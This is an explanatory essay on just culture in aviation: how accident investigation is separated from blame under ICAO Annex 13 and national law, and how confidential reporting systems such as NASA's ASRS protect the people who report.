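# Just culture and the separation of accident investigation from blame and prosecution

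## Why accidents are investigated separately for safety and for blame

Just culture is an arrangement in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment, while gross negligence (a very serious failure of care) and deliberate harm remain punishable. It developed in aviation, where it supports an older rule that the people who investigate a crash to prevent the next one have no power to decide who was at fault. That rule belongs to Annex 13, the part of the international civil aviation rules that governs accident investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that adopts those rules, gives prevention as the sole objective of such an inquiry in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Police, courts, employers and licensing authorities may investigate the same event, but they do so separately. Railways, shipping and some hospital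 systems now have similar arrangements.

### One near-collision and seven proceedings

In an invented case at an English airport, a tower controller lets a maintenance van onto the runway on a foggy morning to check a light. The tower's rules require her to put a red marker on her display as a reminder that something is on the runway, but she leaves it off. Most of her colleagues have done the same for months, because the marker covers part of the screen they need for taxiing aircraft. A phone call interrupts her, and four minutes later she clears an airliner to take off. The pilot sees the van's lights, brakes hard and stops 100 metres short of the van. A flight attendant strains a shoulder.

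Annex 13 classifies this as an incident. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage or structural failure that needs repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other event that affects, or could affect, safe operation.

Seven kinds of proceeding could follow an accident, although an inquest requires a death and ministers rarely order a public inquiry without a disaster. They differ in their standard of proof, which is how sure decision-makers must be of a fact before they rely on it.

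| Proceeding | Question | Standard of proof | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What happened, and what would prevent a repeat? | No fixed legal standard; investigators can call a cause probable or possible | Published findings and non-binding recommendations |
| Employer discipline | Did the employee break the employer's rules or fall below its standards? | In British dismissal law, a reasonable belief after a reasonable investigation | Retraining, warning, removal from duty, dismissal |
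| Licence action by a regulator | Is this person fit and competent to hold the licence? | Varies by country; in the United States, more likely than not | New tests, suspension, loss of the licence |
| Criminal prosecution | Did this person or company commit a defined offence? | The jury or magistrates must be sure | Fine, prison, criminal record |
| Civil claim | Did a breach of duty cause the claimant's loss? | More likely than not | Compensation |
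| Inquest | Who died, and how, when and where? | More likely than not | A public record and a report to prevent future deaths |
| Public inquiry | What happened, and what should change? | None in the statute; chairs usually start from "more likely than not" | Published findings and recommendations |

The safety investigators know from the radio and radar recordings that the controller gave the wrong clearance. They want to find out why it seemed right at the time. The missing marker matters to them because it could mislead any controller on a foggy day, and they will probably recommend a change to the display. ICAO expects the state in charge to produce a preliminary report, which it may keep confidential, within 30 days, and encourages it to publish a final report within twelve months.

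Her employer will act sooner, probably by taking her off duty. After two aircraft began take-offs on crossing runways at Zurich in March 2011, the controller Fabian Hummel lost his place in the tower within about two weeks. The courts eventually acquitted him, but *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) reports that he did not work a training shift there again until April 2021. Employers in the European Union have less freedom to punish staff. According to the Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body*, they may not sanction staff for reporting a safety event, or for appearing in someone else's report, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate breach of the rules. The invented controller knew the rule about the marker, so a literal reading of that exception could cover her.

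Employers can also discipline staff for conduct that an accident merely brings to light. In August 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and employs controllers, moved to fire two controllers at LaGuardia airport in New York after a runway collision in March had killed two Air Canada pilots. *FAA looks to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly runway crash* (Formoso and Prussin, 2026) reports that the reason was that both left work early that night. *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) connects the case to a wider argument about staffing and a workplace practice that controllers call the "early shove". A safety investigator would want to hear about such a practice from everyone in the tower, but dismissals give the others a reason to keep quiet about it.

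In England, recklessly or negligently endangering an aircraft is an offence under *The Air Navigation Order 2016* even if nobody is hurt, and the Order's heaviest penalty is five years in prison. If someone dies, prosecutors could also consider gross negligence manslaughter, which is much harder to prove. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers in its *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance that the conduct must be "truly exceptionally bad", and that even very serious mistakes fall well short. Countries also differ in whether a criminal inquiry starts at all. Skores's *Can pilots be criminally charged after a plane crash?* quotes the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body, on countries that, unlike the United States, automatically open a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation.

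The flight attendant could sue in civil court over the injured shoulder. If the claim succeeded, the controller's employer or its insurer would normally pay the compensation. Compensation does not have to depend on a finding of fault. New Zealand, for example, pays people injured by medical mistakes from a public scheme, while the criminal courts deal with reckless practitioners.

If the pilot had instead braked too late and the van driver had died, a coroner would hold an inquest. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, its conclusion may not appear to settle civil liability or the criminal liability of a named person. A coroner or inquest jury may still conclude that a killing was unlawful, and the Chief Coroner's guidance, *Conclusions*, sets the standard of proof for that at the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. An inquest could therefore reach that conclusion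 on evidence that would leave a criminal jury unsure, and the two results would not contradict each other. Similarly, under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a public inquiry panel cannot rule on liability, but it may make findings of fact even if readers might infer liability from them.

A near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport shows how different the results of the two kinds of investigation can be. In December 1998 the crew of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. According to the case history *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, the controllers' employer made 23 recommendations and the Dutch safety board made nine, all directed at the organisations. The employer's investigators had found ambiguous buttons on a new control panel, an assistant controller without a ground-radar screen, and a coach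 who was also working as supervisor. The prosecutor charged the coach, the trainee and the assistant. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

### Error, negligence, recklessness and deliberate violation

Most of these proceedings depend on what kind of conduct led to the event. The usual terms for describing that conduct come from *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001), a primer for American hospital executives.

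- An error is an act that differs from what the person should have done and that inadvertently causes, or could cause, a bad outcome.
- Negligence is a failure to recognise a risk that the person should have recognised.
- Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- A deliberate violation is a knowing breach of a rule, whether or not the person sees any danger in it.

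More than one label can fit the same event. The controller made an error when she cleared the airliner, and a court might well call it negligent, since a careful controller would have remembered the van. Leaving the marker off was a deliberate violation. It was reckless only if she saw the danger and went ahead, which seems unlikely when everyone in the tower did the same. Such habits are common. Marx cites one US airline where more than half of maintenance mishaps involved someone knowingly breaking company policy, mostly because local practice had drifted from the manual without anyone noticing the added risk.

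Definitions of gross negligence differ on whether a person must have been aware of the risk. Marx treats it as another name for recklessness, which requires this awareness. In English manslaughter law, the CPS describes an objective test, under which a jury can convict someone who never noticed the danger. A rule that protects everything short of gross negligence therefore protects different people in different countries.

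Just culture replaced the earlier no-blame culture, in which no unsafe act is punished. In the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason writes that the no-blame culture recognised honest error, but ignored people who wilfully take dangerous risks and offered no way to tell culpable acts from blameless ones. Just culture still protects people who make honest errors, but allows punishment for acts beyond a certain line.

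### The argument for separation

The case for keeping safety investigations apart from blame is a chain of four claims.

1. Only the people involved know some of the facts. The recordings show when the controller cleared the airliner. They do not show that her colleagues had stopped using the marker, or why. The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture* page makes the same point about minor events, which generally come to light only if staff report them.
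2. People tell less when telling can hurt them. Marx imagines a hospital worker who labels blood samples away from the bedside, against the rules, so that she can turn off a light that is bothering the patient. She then labels another patient's blood by mistake. If she expected discipline for breaking the rule, Marx asks, would she have described following it and professed not to know how the mix-up occurred? Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, makes the claim about whole workforces. Moxon, in FlightGlobal, quotes the agency's warning that unwarranted prosecution breeds a "don't get caught" culture, with the Schiphol case as its example.
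3. Lost facts mean lost lessons. If all the investigators learn is that a controller forgot a van, the airport retrains one controller. The marker goes on covering the screen.
4. Lost lessons cost lives. Some months later another controller forgets another van, and the fog is thicker.

Each claim depends on the one before it, so if one fails, the whole argument is weaker. The claim that only the people involved know what happened is strong for motives and local habits but weaker for movements and words, which machines now record in detail. The claim that fear of punishment keeps people silent is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs evidence even though it sounds like common sense. The final step is the hardest to measure, because fatal airline accidents are rare and have many causes.

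Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is narrower than some of its supporters suppose. The argument counts against punishing people for what they have disclosed. It does not apply in the same way to a prosecutor who builds a case from radar recordings and the tower's written rules, without using the controller's interview. The controller may not trust that distinction the morning after the event, and much of the design of later arrangements is meant to give her reasons to trust it.

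### The argument against it

Punishment may prevent carelessness. In a passage that Marx reprints, the drafters of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code argued that people who know they may be convicted for careless conduct have an extra motive to take care beforehand. The legal scholars Robinson and Grall disagree, arguing that negligent people are unaware of the risk and so are arguably neither blameworthy nor deterrable. Which argument applies depends largely on the moment considered. The threat of punishment could not have made the controller remember the van, since she did not choose to forget it, but it might well have made her use the marker. It would also have given her a reason to deny leaving the marker off, so investigators are most likely to lose information about the conduct that punishment is most able to deter.

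Some people also seem not to learn by gentler means, and a reporting system has little to offer in such cases. In 2021 a Dutch judge gave a 74-year-old pilot a higher penalty than usual for breaking the rules of the traffic circuit at Hilversum, the set path aircraft fly around the airfield. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *A fine for the pilot* (2021), the penalty was higher because of the pilot's attitude after the violation, which the prosecutors called arrogant.

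Victims and their families want to know who was responsible, and they want someone with authority to say so in public. Their claim to this does not depend on whether punishment makes anyone safer. Even a thorough safety report cannot satisfy it if the report lists causes without assigning responsibility. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 loss of Flight 447 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, in which 228 people died. "Justice has absolutely been done," said Daniele Lamy, whose son died in the crash (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026).

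Courts do not reliably deliver it either. Investigating judges dismissed the Flight 447 case in 2019, and a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. Both companies were later convicted, and Airbus (2026) notes that the conviction went against the public prosecutor's submissions. Both are appealing, so seventeen years after the crash the families still have no final judgment. In the Associated Press' *Air France 2009 crash verdict sparks mixed emotions among families*, the head of a Brazilian victims' association said that justice had yet to be served.

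Another worry is that secrecy shields organisations. A rule that keeps the controller's interview out of court protects her, but it may also keep out the fact that her managers knew about the marker and did nothing. Criminal courts can sometimes look beyond individuals to the organisation. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding judge in the Flight 447 ruling criticised the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. At Schiphol, prosecutors pursued only individuals, and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) concedes that the controllers' employer was angry and thought the organisation itself should have stood trial. The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), which went to the House of Lords in July, would require public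 bodies and officials to be open with inquiries, an obligation known as a duty of candour. Rules can protect what a frightened employee tells an investigator and still force her employer to disclose what it knew, but they have to provide for both.

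## Giving the investigator a mandate that excludes blame

Investigators can avoid questions of fault only if the law that creates their office excludes those questions from their work. In aviation, international rules set the purpose of an investigation, and national law determines who investigates and who can interfere.

### The treaty and its annex

Article 26 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, requires a member state to hold an inquiry when an aircraft from another member state crashes on its territory and the crash causes death or serious injury, or points to a serious technical defect. The state holding the inquiry must let the country of registration send observers and must send it the findings. It has to follow ICAO's procedure only as far as its own laws permit. Article 26 does not mention blame, so a state could comply by appointing a judge whose only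 aim was to find a culprit.

The ban on blame comes from Annex 13, which binds states less tightly than the Convention itself. An annex contains standards, which use "shall", and recommended practices, which use "should". It also has notes and attachments, which explain and guide but impose no duties. Article 38 of the Convention allows a state to depart even from a standard by notifying ICAO of the difference.

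ICAO's governing council settled how far that right goes when it adopted the first Annex 13 in April 1951. According to the foreword of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), a state may deviate from anything in the Annex except its existing duties under Article 26 to hold the inquiry, admit the observers and share the findings. A government can therefore opt out of the no-blame rule but must still investigate. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident Inquiry* (1966) includes a supplement listing differences that states had filed by June 1952, six months after the first edition took effect.

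Three standards in the current edition set out the mandate. Standard 3.1 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Standard 3.2 requires each state to set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulators and of anyone else who could interfere. Standard 5.4.1 requires the investigation to be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that apportion blame.

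### How the wording hardened

The 1951 edition contained none of this. In the foreword's list of amendments, the first to deal with the objective of an investigation is the fifth, which the council adopted in December 1975 and which applied from August 1976. For its first 25 years, then, the Annex set out how states should run an inquiry but did not state its purpose.

The next big change, which applied from November 1994, made prevention the "sole" objective of an investigation instead of the "fundamental" one, which ruled out any second purpose. The same amendment introduced the separation of investigations from judicial proceedings, but only as a recommended practice.

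ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001), the edition that followed, had standard 3.1 in its current wording but still had no standard requiring an independent authority. It defined causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, without stating whether a cause implies fault. It also required the first notification of an accident, which goes to several governments, to include the pilot's name.

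In November 2010 ICAO made the separation of accident investigations from judicial proceedings a standard. It amended the definition of causes to specify that identifying them does not imply fault or liability, and the definition of a safety recommendation to specify that it never creates a presumption of blame. It also replaced the pilot's name with the pilot's qualifications in the notification.

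The standard on independence came last, in November 2016. ICAO's *Proposal for the amendment of Annex 13* (2013), a letter to governments, had explained that an independent authority could still answer to a ministry or parliament for its money, administration and working methods. But it had to be functionally separate from the regulator and from others with a stake in the result. This matters because a regulator may have approved the equipment or procedure that went wrong. The letter also reported that 54.4 per cent of states had no law or regulation providing for such independence, and that 26.8 per cent had not designated any agency to investigate accidents.

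A standard alone does not change this. Canada's 2022 paper *ICAO Efforts to Enhance the Credibility and Transparency of Annex 13* reports that accident investigation received an average implementation score of 57 per cent in ICAO's audits, the lowest of any area they cover. Auditors repeatedly found that states had trouble setting up an independent authority and keeping its work separate from the judicial investigation.

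### Three versions in national and regional law

Regulation 996/2010 applies directly in every EU country, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU, so it would govern the near-collision with the maintenance van. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada are permanent boards that investigate accidents in several kinds of transport.

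| | European Union | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the investigators? | Each state sets up an authority and chooses its head; the authority names the investigator in charge | The president nominates five board members and the Senate confirms them; the board's staff investigate | The federal cabinet appoints up to five board members; the board's staff investigate |
| Who can stop them? | Nobody may instruct the authority on how to run an investigation | Nobody can end an investigation, but the attorney general can give the FBI the lead if a deliberate crime seems likely | The governing Act gives ministers no power to end an investigation |
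| What may the report say? | Causes and contributing factors, without naming the people involved; it must state that its purpose is not to apportion blame | The facts and the "cause or probable cause"; no part of the board's report is admissible in a suit for damages | Causes and contributing factors in full, but no finding of fault or liability |

The EU version protects the investigation mainly by requiring that authorities "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody" when they investigate. BEA (2024), the French investigation authority, notes that since 2018 an EU authority may decide not to investigate if nobody has died or been seriously injured and the aircraft is unmanned or weighs no more than 2,250 kilograms. The authority must first consider what lessons it would expect to learn.

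The American version focuses more on how the report is used afterwards. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 barred the use of accident reports in damages suits, long before Annex 13 mentioned blame. Today the bar covers the board's report, including its analysis and conclusions, but courts generally admit the factual reports of individual investigators. The bar applies only to civil claims for damages, so it does not bind prosecutors, licensing authorities or employers. Regulation 996/2010 has no equivalent bar on using a published final report.

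Legal guarantees of tenure also depend on governments respecting them. The US statute allows the president to remove a board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than three of the five members may belong to one party. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who challenged the dismissal in court. Removing a member does not stop an investigation, but members vote on the final report, so whoever controls the board's membership has some influence over its conclusions.

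Canada's Act sets out the limits of a no-blame mandate most explicitly. The board may not assign fault, but it also may not hold back findings "merely because fault or liability might be inferred" from them. Parliament evidently foresaw that a board anxious to avoid assigning blame might leave out a cause that embarrassed someone. The Act also makes the board's findings non-binding in legal and disciplinary proceedings, so people can still infer fault from them, but the inference has no automatic legal effect.

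### Stating a cause without assigning fault

Annex 13 defines a cause as something that led to the accident, and a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. ICAO added the definition of a contributing factor in 2013, and a report may use either term or both.

A factor contributed to an accident if the accident would have been less likely without it. If the marker had been in place, the controller would have been more likely to remember the van. The risk would also have been lower without the phone call, the fog or the awkward display. This test does not require comparing her with a careful controller, as a court would to find negligence. A report can therefore describe a cause completely and still leave negligence undecided, provided that its wording does not reintroduce the comparison.

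| Assigns fault | States a cause |
|---|---|
| The controller negligently failed to display the runway marker. | No marker was on the display when the controller cleared the airliner. Most controllers at the airport had stopped using it because it covered part of the screen they needed for taxiing aircraft. |
| The controller let a phone call distract her from her duty. | A phone call interrupted the controller while the van was on the runway. She cleared the airliner four minutes later. |
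| Managers irresponsibly tolerated a breach of the rules. | Managers knew that controllers had stopped using the marker. They changed neither the rule nor the display. |

The versions on the right drop words such as "failed" and "negligently" and add an explanation. They are more useful for prevention because they identify a display that somebody can redesign. They still contain all the facts that a reader could use to blame the controller. Her employer can learn from the first row that she left the marker off, and can compare that with the tower's written rules.

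American reports make the problem worse by ending with a short statement of probable cause. After a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the NTSB found the probable cause to be "the captain's inappropriate response to the activation of the stick shaker", a device that warns of an approaching stall. The board listed the airline's inadequate procedures for flying in icing conditions as a contributing factor. Calling the captain's response "inappropriate" means comparing him with a pilot who would have responded correctly, which is close to what a court does when it decides whether someone was negligent.

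The form of the finding encourages the same reading. Board members vote on it, much as a panel of judges would. The word "probable" resembles the civil standard of proof, and in American criminal law "probable cause" is what police need for an arrest. A one-sentence finding also tends to name the act nearest to the crash, usually one by a pilot or controller. Earlier decisions by managers and designers tend to appear further down. Canadian reports avoid part of this problem by listing findings on causes and contributing factors together, without picking a principal one.

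A disclaimer can do little to offset the blame implied by an adjective like "inappropriate". Legislators who want to keep blame out of a report could drop the requirement to name a single cause, as well as tell courts how to treat the report.

### When the state is a suspect: Amendment 20

The mandate is especially hard to uphold when someone may have brought an aircraft down deliberately, because a government can then argue that the matter belongs to the police or the security services. It is hardest to uphold when the government's own forces may have done it.

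In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Under Annex 13, Iran led the investigation because the aircraft crashed there. Iran's final report in 2021 attributed the launch to a missile unit that had misidentified the airliner. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, objected that the report did not properly explain why the error happened.

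Two years later, with the support of the EU and others, Canada asked ICAO to treat such cases as a conflict of interest. Canada argued that people may see anything a state in this position does as an attempt to play down its own responsibility or to blame another country. Its safety recommendations then lose credibility abroad, even if it has fully followed the Annex.

The ICAO council adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, and it will apply from 23 November 2028. In its announcement, ICAO said that some states had ended investigations after suspected unlawful interference, its term for acts such as sabotage or hijacking, or had handed them over entirely to other organisations. Final reports came late or never appeared. The amendment addresses three problems, but its provisions on them differ in legal force. The details here come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a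 Council Decision* (2026), which described the draft amendment two months before the vote.

- **Completion.** A state must finish the safety investigation and publish a final report even if it suspects a crime. The draft put this in a note clarifying the existing duty.
- **Delegation.** A state with a real or apparent conflict of interest is encouraged to hand the investigation to another state or a regional body, or to invite observers from ICAO or third countries. This is voluntary guidance in a new attachment.
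- **Evidence.** Investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay. The draft deleted the word "available" before "evidential material", because a government could read it as permission to withhold sensitive data.

Of the three changes, only the one on evidence rewords a binding rule. The other two are weaker, partly by design, because the Convention rests on state sovereignty and Canada's own proposal accepted that the state where the aircraft came down would stay in charge. The note on completion at least makes it harder for a government to claim that a criminal inquiry releases it from the duty to finish the accident investigation. The guidance on delegation takes effect only if the state with the most to hide consents.

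Delegation can work when a state agrees to it. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, the country with the most victims. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that a Buk missile had brought the aircraft down, and left it to the criminal investigation to determine who fired it. The Board also examined why airliners were still flying over a war zone, the question most likely to help prevent another such loss.

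EU countries will probably have little to change. The European Commission saw no need to amend Regulation 996/2010, but it planned to check the adopted text for differences that member states might have to notify.

### Accidents with no published report

An investigator's mandate is of little use if the investigation is never made public. If the final report takes longer than the expected twelve months, Annex 13 requires a public progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. In 2026, two organisations published figures on how often final reports appear.

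The *Annual Safety Report* of IATA, the airlines' international trade association, found that investigations had been completed for only 63 per cent of the 203 accidents it recorded from 2019 to 2023. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) found final reports for about 58 per cent of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, but for only about 41 per cent of the fatal ones. The Foundation counted 59 fatal accidents in those years, which would leave roughly 35 without a final report.

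Other published figures are lower, mostly because they are older or count different events. Ryan (2026), in *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*, repeats a count of 140 completed investigations out of 268. That count dates from June 2024, according to the *Joint Position Paper* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, and several other bodies. ACVFFI (2025), a federation of crash victims' associations, cites a rate of 36 per cent for 2018 to 2022, but that figure includes serious incidents as well as accidents.

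Some of these reports are only late. In the first half of 2025 IATA had found reports for 118 of the same 203 accidents, or 58 per cent, according to figures ICAO reproduced in a presentation, so about ten more appeared in less than a year. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025, which killed 260 people, still had no final report in November 2026, but the Indian authority had issued the required anniversary statement. When an authority has done this, a missing report does not show that anyone has broken the rules.

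The regional breakdown points towards a shortage of money and skills. In that presentation, five accidents in Africa had a final report and 31 did not, compared with 43 and 14 in North America. Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety* says that governments usually cite a lack of capacity or resources, but that IATA thinks politics can be inferred as a factor in some cases.

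There is some evidence from South America that attention and practical help get overdue reports finished. From August 2025, ICAO's regional office telephoned or visited every authority with an overdue report, published the status of each case, and arranged technical help for Bolivia and Paraguay. According to ICAO's *From Numbers to Data* (2026), 28 of the 35 accidents on the office's list had a final report by August 2026, including two delivered by the assistance project. The paper compares this 80 per cent with global rates of 36 to 57 per cent. The comparison favours the region because its list goes back to 2016 and older cases have had longer to finish. The paper also gives no rate from before the campaign, so it cannot show how much the calls achieved. Still, governments determined to suppress a report would be unlikely to release it because ICAO called.

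These counts don't show why a report is missing. An authority with two investigators and no laboratory looks the same in the data as one whose minister has ordered it to stop. Interference could explain the low rate for fatal accidents, since deaths attract prosecutors and politicians, but so could the greater difficulty of investigating a destroyed aircraft whose crew is dead. ICAO would need to ask each state why its report was delayed, and ask the investigators separately whether anyone had withheld evidence or tried to direct their work, to distinguish between these explanations.

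Interference can also go undetected in the figures, because a government may influence a report and then publish it on time. Iran published its report on Flight 752 fourteen months after the crash, and a tally of published reports would count it as a completed investigation.

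## Designing a reporting system that protects the people who report

Safety investigators mostly arrive after a crash or a near miss. In the invented near-collision, everyone in the tower had known for months that controllers left the runway marker off, but nobody outside had a reason to ask. A reporting system lets staff pass on that kind of knowledge early and gives them some protection for doing so.

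The United States set up its reporting system after a crash that a shared report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an ambiguous clearance on the approach to Washington Dulles, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. According to Flying's *ASRS*, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier and told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

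Three systems show most of the choices open to a designer.

- The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States is voluntary. The space agency NASA has run it for the FAA since 1976.
- A Danish law of 2001 obliges pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report, and promises immunity to people who do.
- EU Regulation 376/2014 requires both mandatory and voluntary reporting systems in every member state, which now includes Denmark's.

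### Mandatory or voluntary

A voluntary system collects only what people choose to report, so it is a poor guide to how often something happens. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, notes that most early reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professionally flown aircraft. Amateur pilots, who could have told NASA more about weather problems, rarely filed reports.

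A legal duty to report should produce a fuller record, but it also requires people to give evidence against themselves. Danish pilots had filed occurrence reports for years with no protection against prosecution or release to the press, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Controllers were keeping quiet about aircraft that had come too close together because they feared sanctions. Parliament therefore passed a law that both required reporting and protected it, making it an offence to fail to report or to disclose a report.

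A duty to report works best for events that can be listed in advance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires controllers, pilots and others to report listed types of event, including collisions and near-collisions, within 72 hours. It also provides a voluntary channel for anything else that a person sees as a hazard. The near-collision with the van belongs in the mandatory channel. The unused marker, on a day when nothing went wrong, probably belongs in the voluntary one, so a system with only a mandatory list could easily miss it.

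If people are required to report but aren't protected enough, they will tend to report little beyond what radar or a witness has already captured. A designer can check for this by counting how many reports contain something the authorities could not have learned elsewhere.

### Anonymous, confidential or open

Anonymous reports are the safest to send, but they are also the hardest to use because nobody can call the writer to clarify them. In the early years of ASRS, about 16 per cent of reports needed such a call. Anonymity also complicates immunity, since a person who wants protection has to prove that a report exists.

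NASA's aviation safety report form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst can use the strip to phone the reporter. NASA then stamps it with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. The report is therefore confidential for a few days and anonymous after that, and the reporter holds the only proof of having filed it. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current guidance, states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality. However, NASA does pass on reports of accidents and crimes with the reporter's name attached.

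Other systems keep the reporter's name longer because they use it for more purposes. At Naviair, the Danish air traffic company, the duty supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an article by Naviair's head of incident investigation, lists three grounds on which investigators may give management a name: doubts about competence, gross negligence and substance abuse.

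Removing names from a report may not be enough to conceal who was involved. In a small tower, "a controller cleared an airliner while a van was on the runway" identifies the controller to everyone who works there. The EU Regulation therefore distinguishes disidentified information, which has no names or addresses, from anonymised information, which also omits the organisation's name and any other detail that would let a reader work out who was involved. The American pilots' and controllers' organisations obtained a similar protection in 1976, when the FAA agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the ASRS database.

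Each detail deleted from a report protects someone but leaves the analyst with less information. Langhorne Bond, an FAA administrator, complained in 1979 that much of the ASRS data was nearly a year old and that nobody could verify it, whereas the FAA knew the sources of its own data. Leaving names in the reports would meet that objection, but only if people were still willing to file them.

### Who receives the report

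The first American programme, which began in April 1975, sent reports straight to the regulator, the FAA. Under the terms in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive discipline against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA promised anonymity only as far as the law permitted, and reporters who wanted it had to tick a box on the form.

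Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Some of their members had taken part in an earlier FAA study of near-collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA came to accept that its role as enforcer was the obstacle. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the agency's explanation that this role would discourage people "from trusting and using the new program". NASA had researchers who studied human error and no power to suspend licences, so in 1976 it took over as what both agencies called an honest broker.

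According to Eisenbraun, the number of reports rose about tenfold when the NASA programme began. Immunity alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because the FAA had already offered it on much the same terms. Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably mattered a good deal, but the pilots' and controllers' organisations also started recommending the programme to their members at that point.

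An outside body that receives safety reports has little power to fix the problems they describe. NASA can alert the FAA to a hazard, but it cannot order a tower to redesign a display. The FAA later added a programme for its own controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which puts a committee between the reporter and the employer. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Reporting Programs* (2021), the committee's three members represent management, the union and the safety regulator, and they decide by consensus. They can formally request corrective action, and the office responsible must answer with a plan. If two successive committees cannot agree on a report, the programme normally deletes it.

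European reports usually go first to the employer, which must appoint someone to handle them independently and must pass them to a national authority within another 72 hours. That authority may be the aviation regulator, the accident investigators or another independent body. The Regulation therefore allows the regulator to receive reports, the arrangement that failed in the United States, and relies on confidentiality rules to make this acceptable. Whether staff trust those rules probably depends on how the regulator has treated people in the past.

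ASRS also depends on the FAA for money, although it keeps the agency at a distance. According to NASA's *ASRS and Related Reporting Systems*, the operating contract could be worth about $38.4 million and has options running to April 2029. NASA raised the contract's ceiling in February 2026. In *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, Dyer treated a 2025 request for public comments as a threat to the programme. But PRIA's *NASA Seeks Input to Keep Pilot Reports Flying Smoothly* shows that NASA made the request under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which concerns the burden of filling in government forms.

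### What immunity covers

A promise not to use a report is different from a promise not to punish the event. Suppose an air traffic controller reports an incident and the airliner's pilot also telephones the regulator. If the law only bars use of her report, the regulator can still suspend her licence based on the pilot's account and the radio recording. If the law bars punishment for the event, the regulator cannot suspend her, however it found out.

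Barring the authorities from using a report against the person who filed it leaves them no worse off than if that person had kept silent. Barring them from punishing the person at all means they give up cases they could have proved without the report. But it also gives people a reason to report events that others witnessed, which a bar on use gives them almost no reason to do. Air Facts Journal points out that when the FAA investigates a pilot, it usually has other information about the incident.

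American pilots have both kinds of protection. A federal regulation, *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, forbids the FAA to use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. It does not cover accidents or criminal offences. Protection from punishment comes from FAA policy and is only partial. The agency may still record a finding that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if four conditions hold.

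1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the person knew or should have known about it.

Dyer describes this as immunity that a person can use only once every five years. More exactly, people can file as many reports as they like, but a finding on record rules out a waiver for the next five years. The finding stays on record even when the FAA waives a pilot's penalty.

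These conditions came out of a dispute in 1979, when a timely report by one person still protected everyone involved in an event. Bond proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the bar on use. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116 because of the waiver. He also cited an airline that gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

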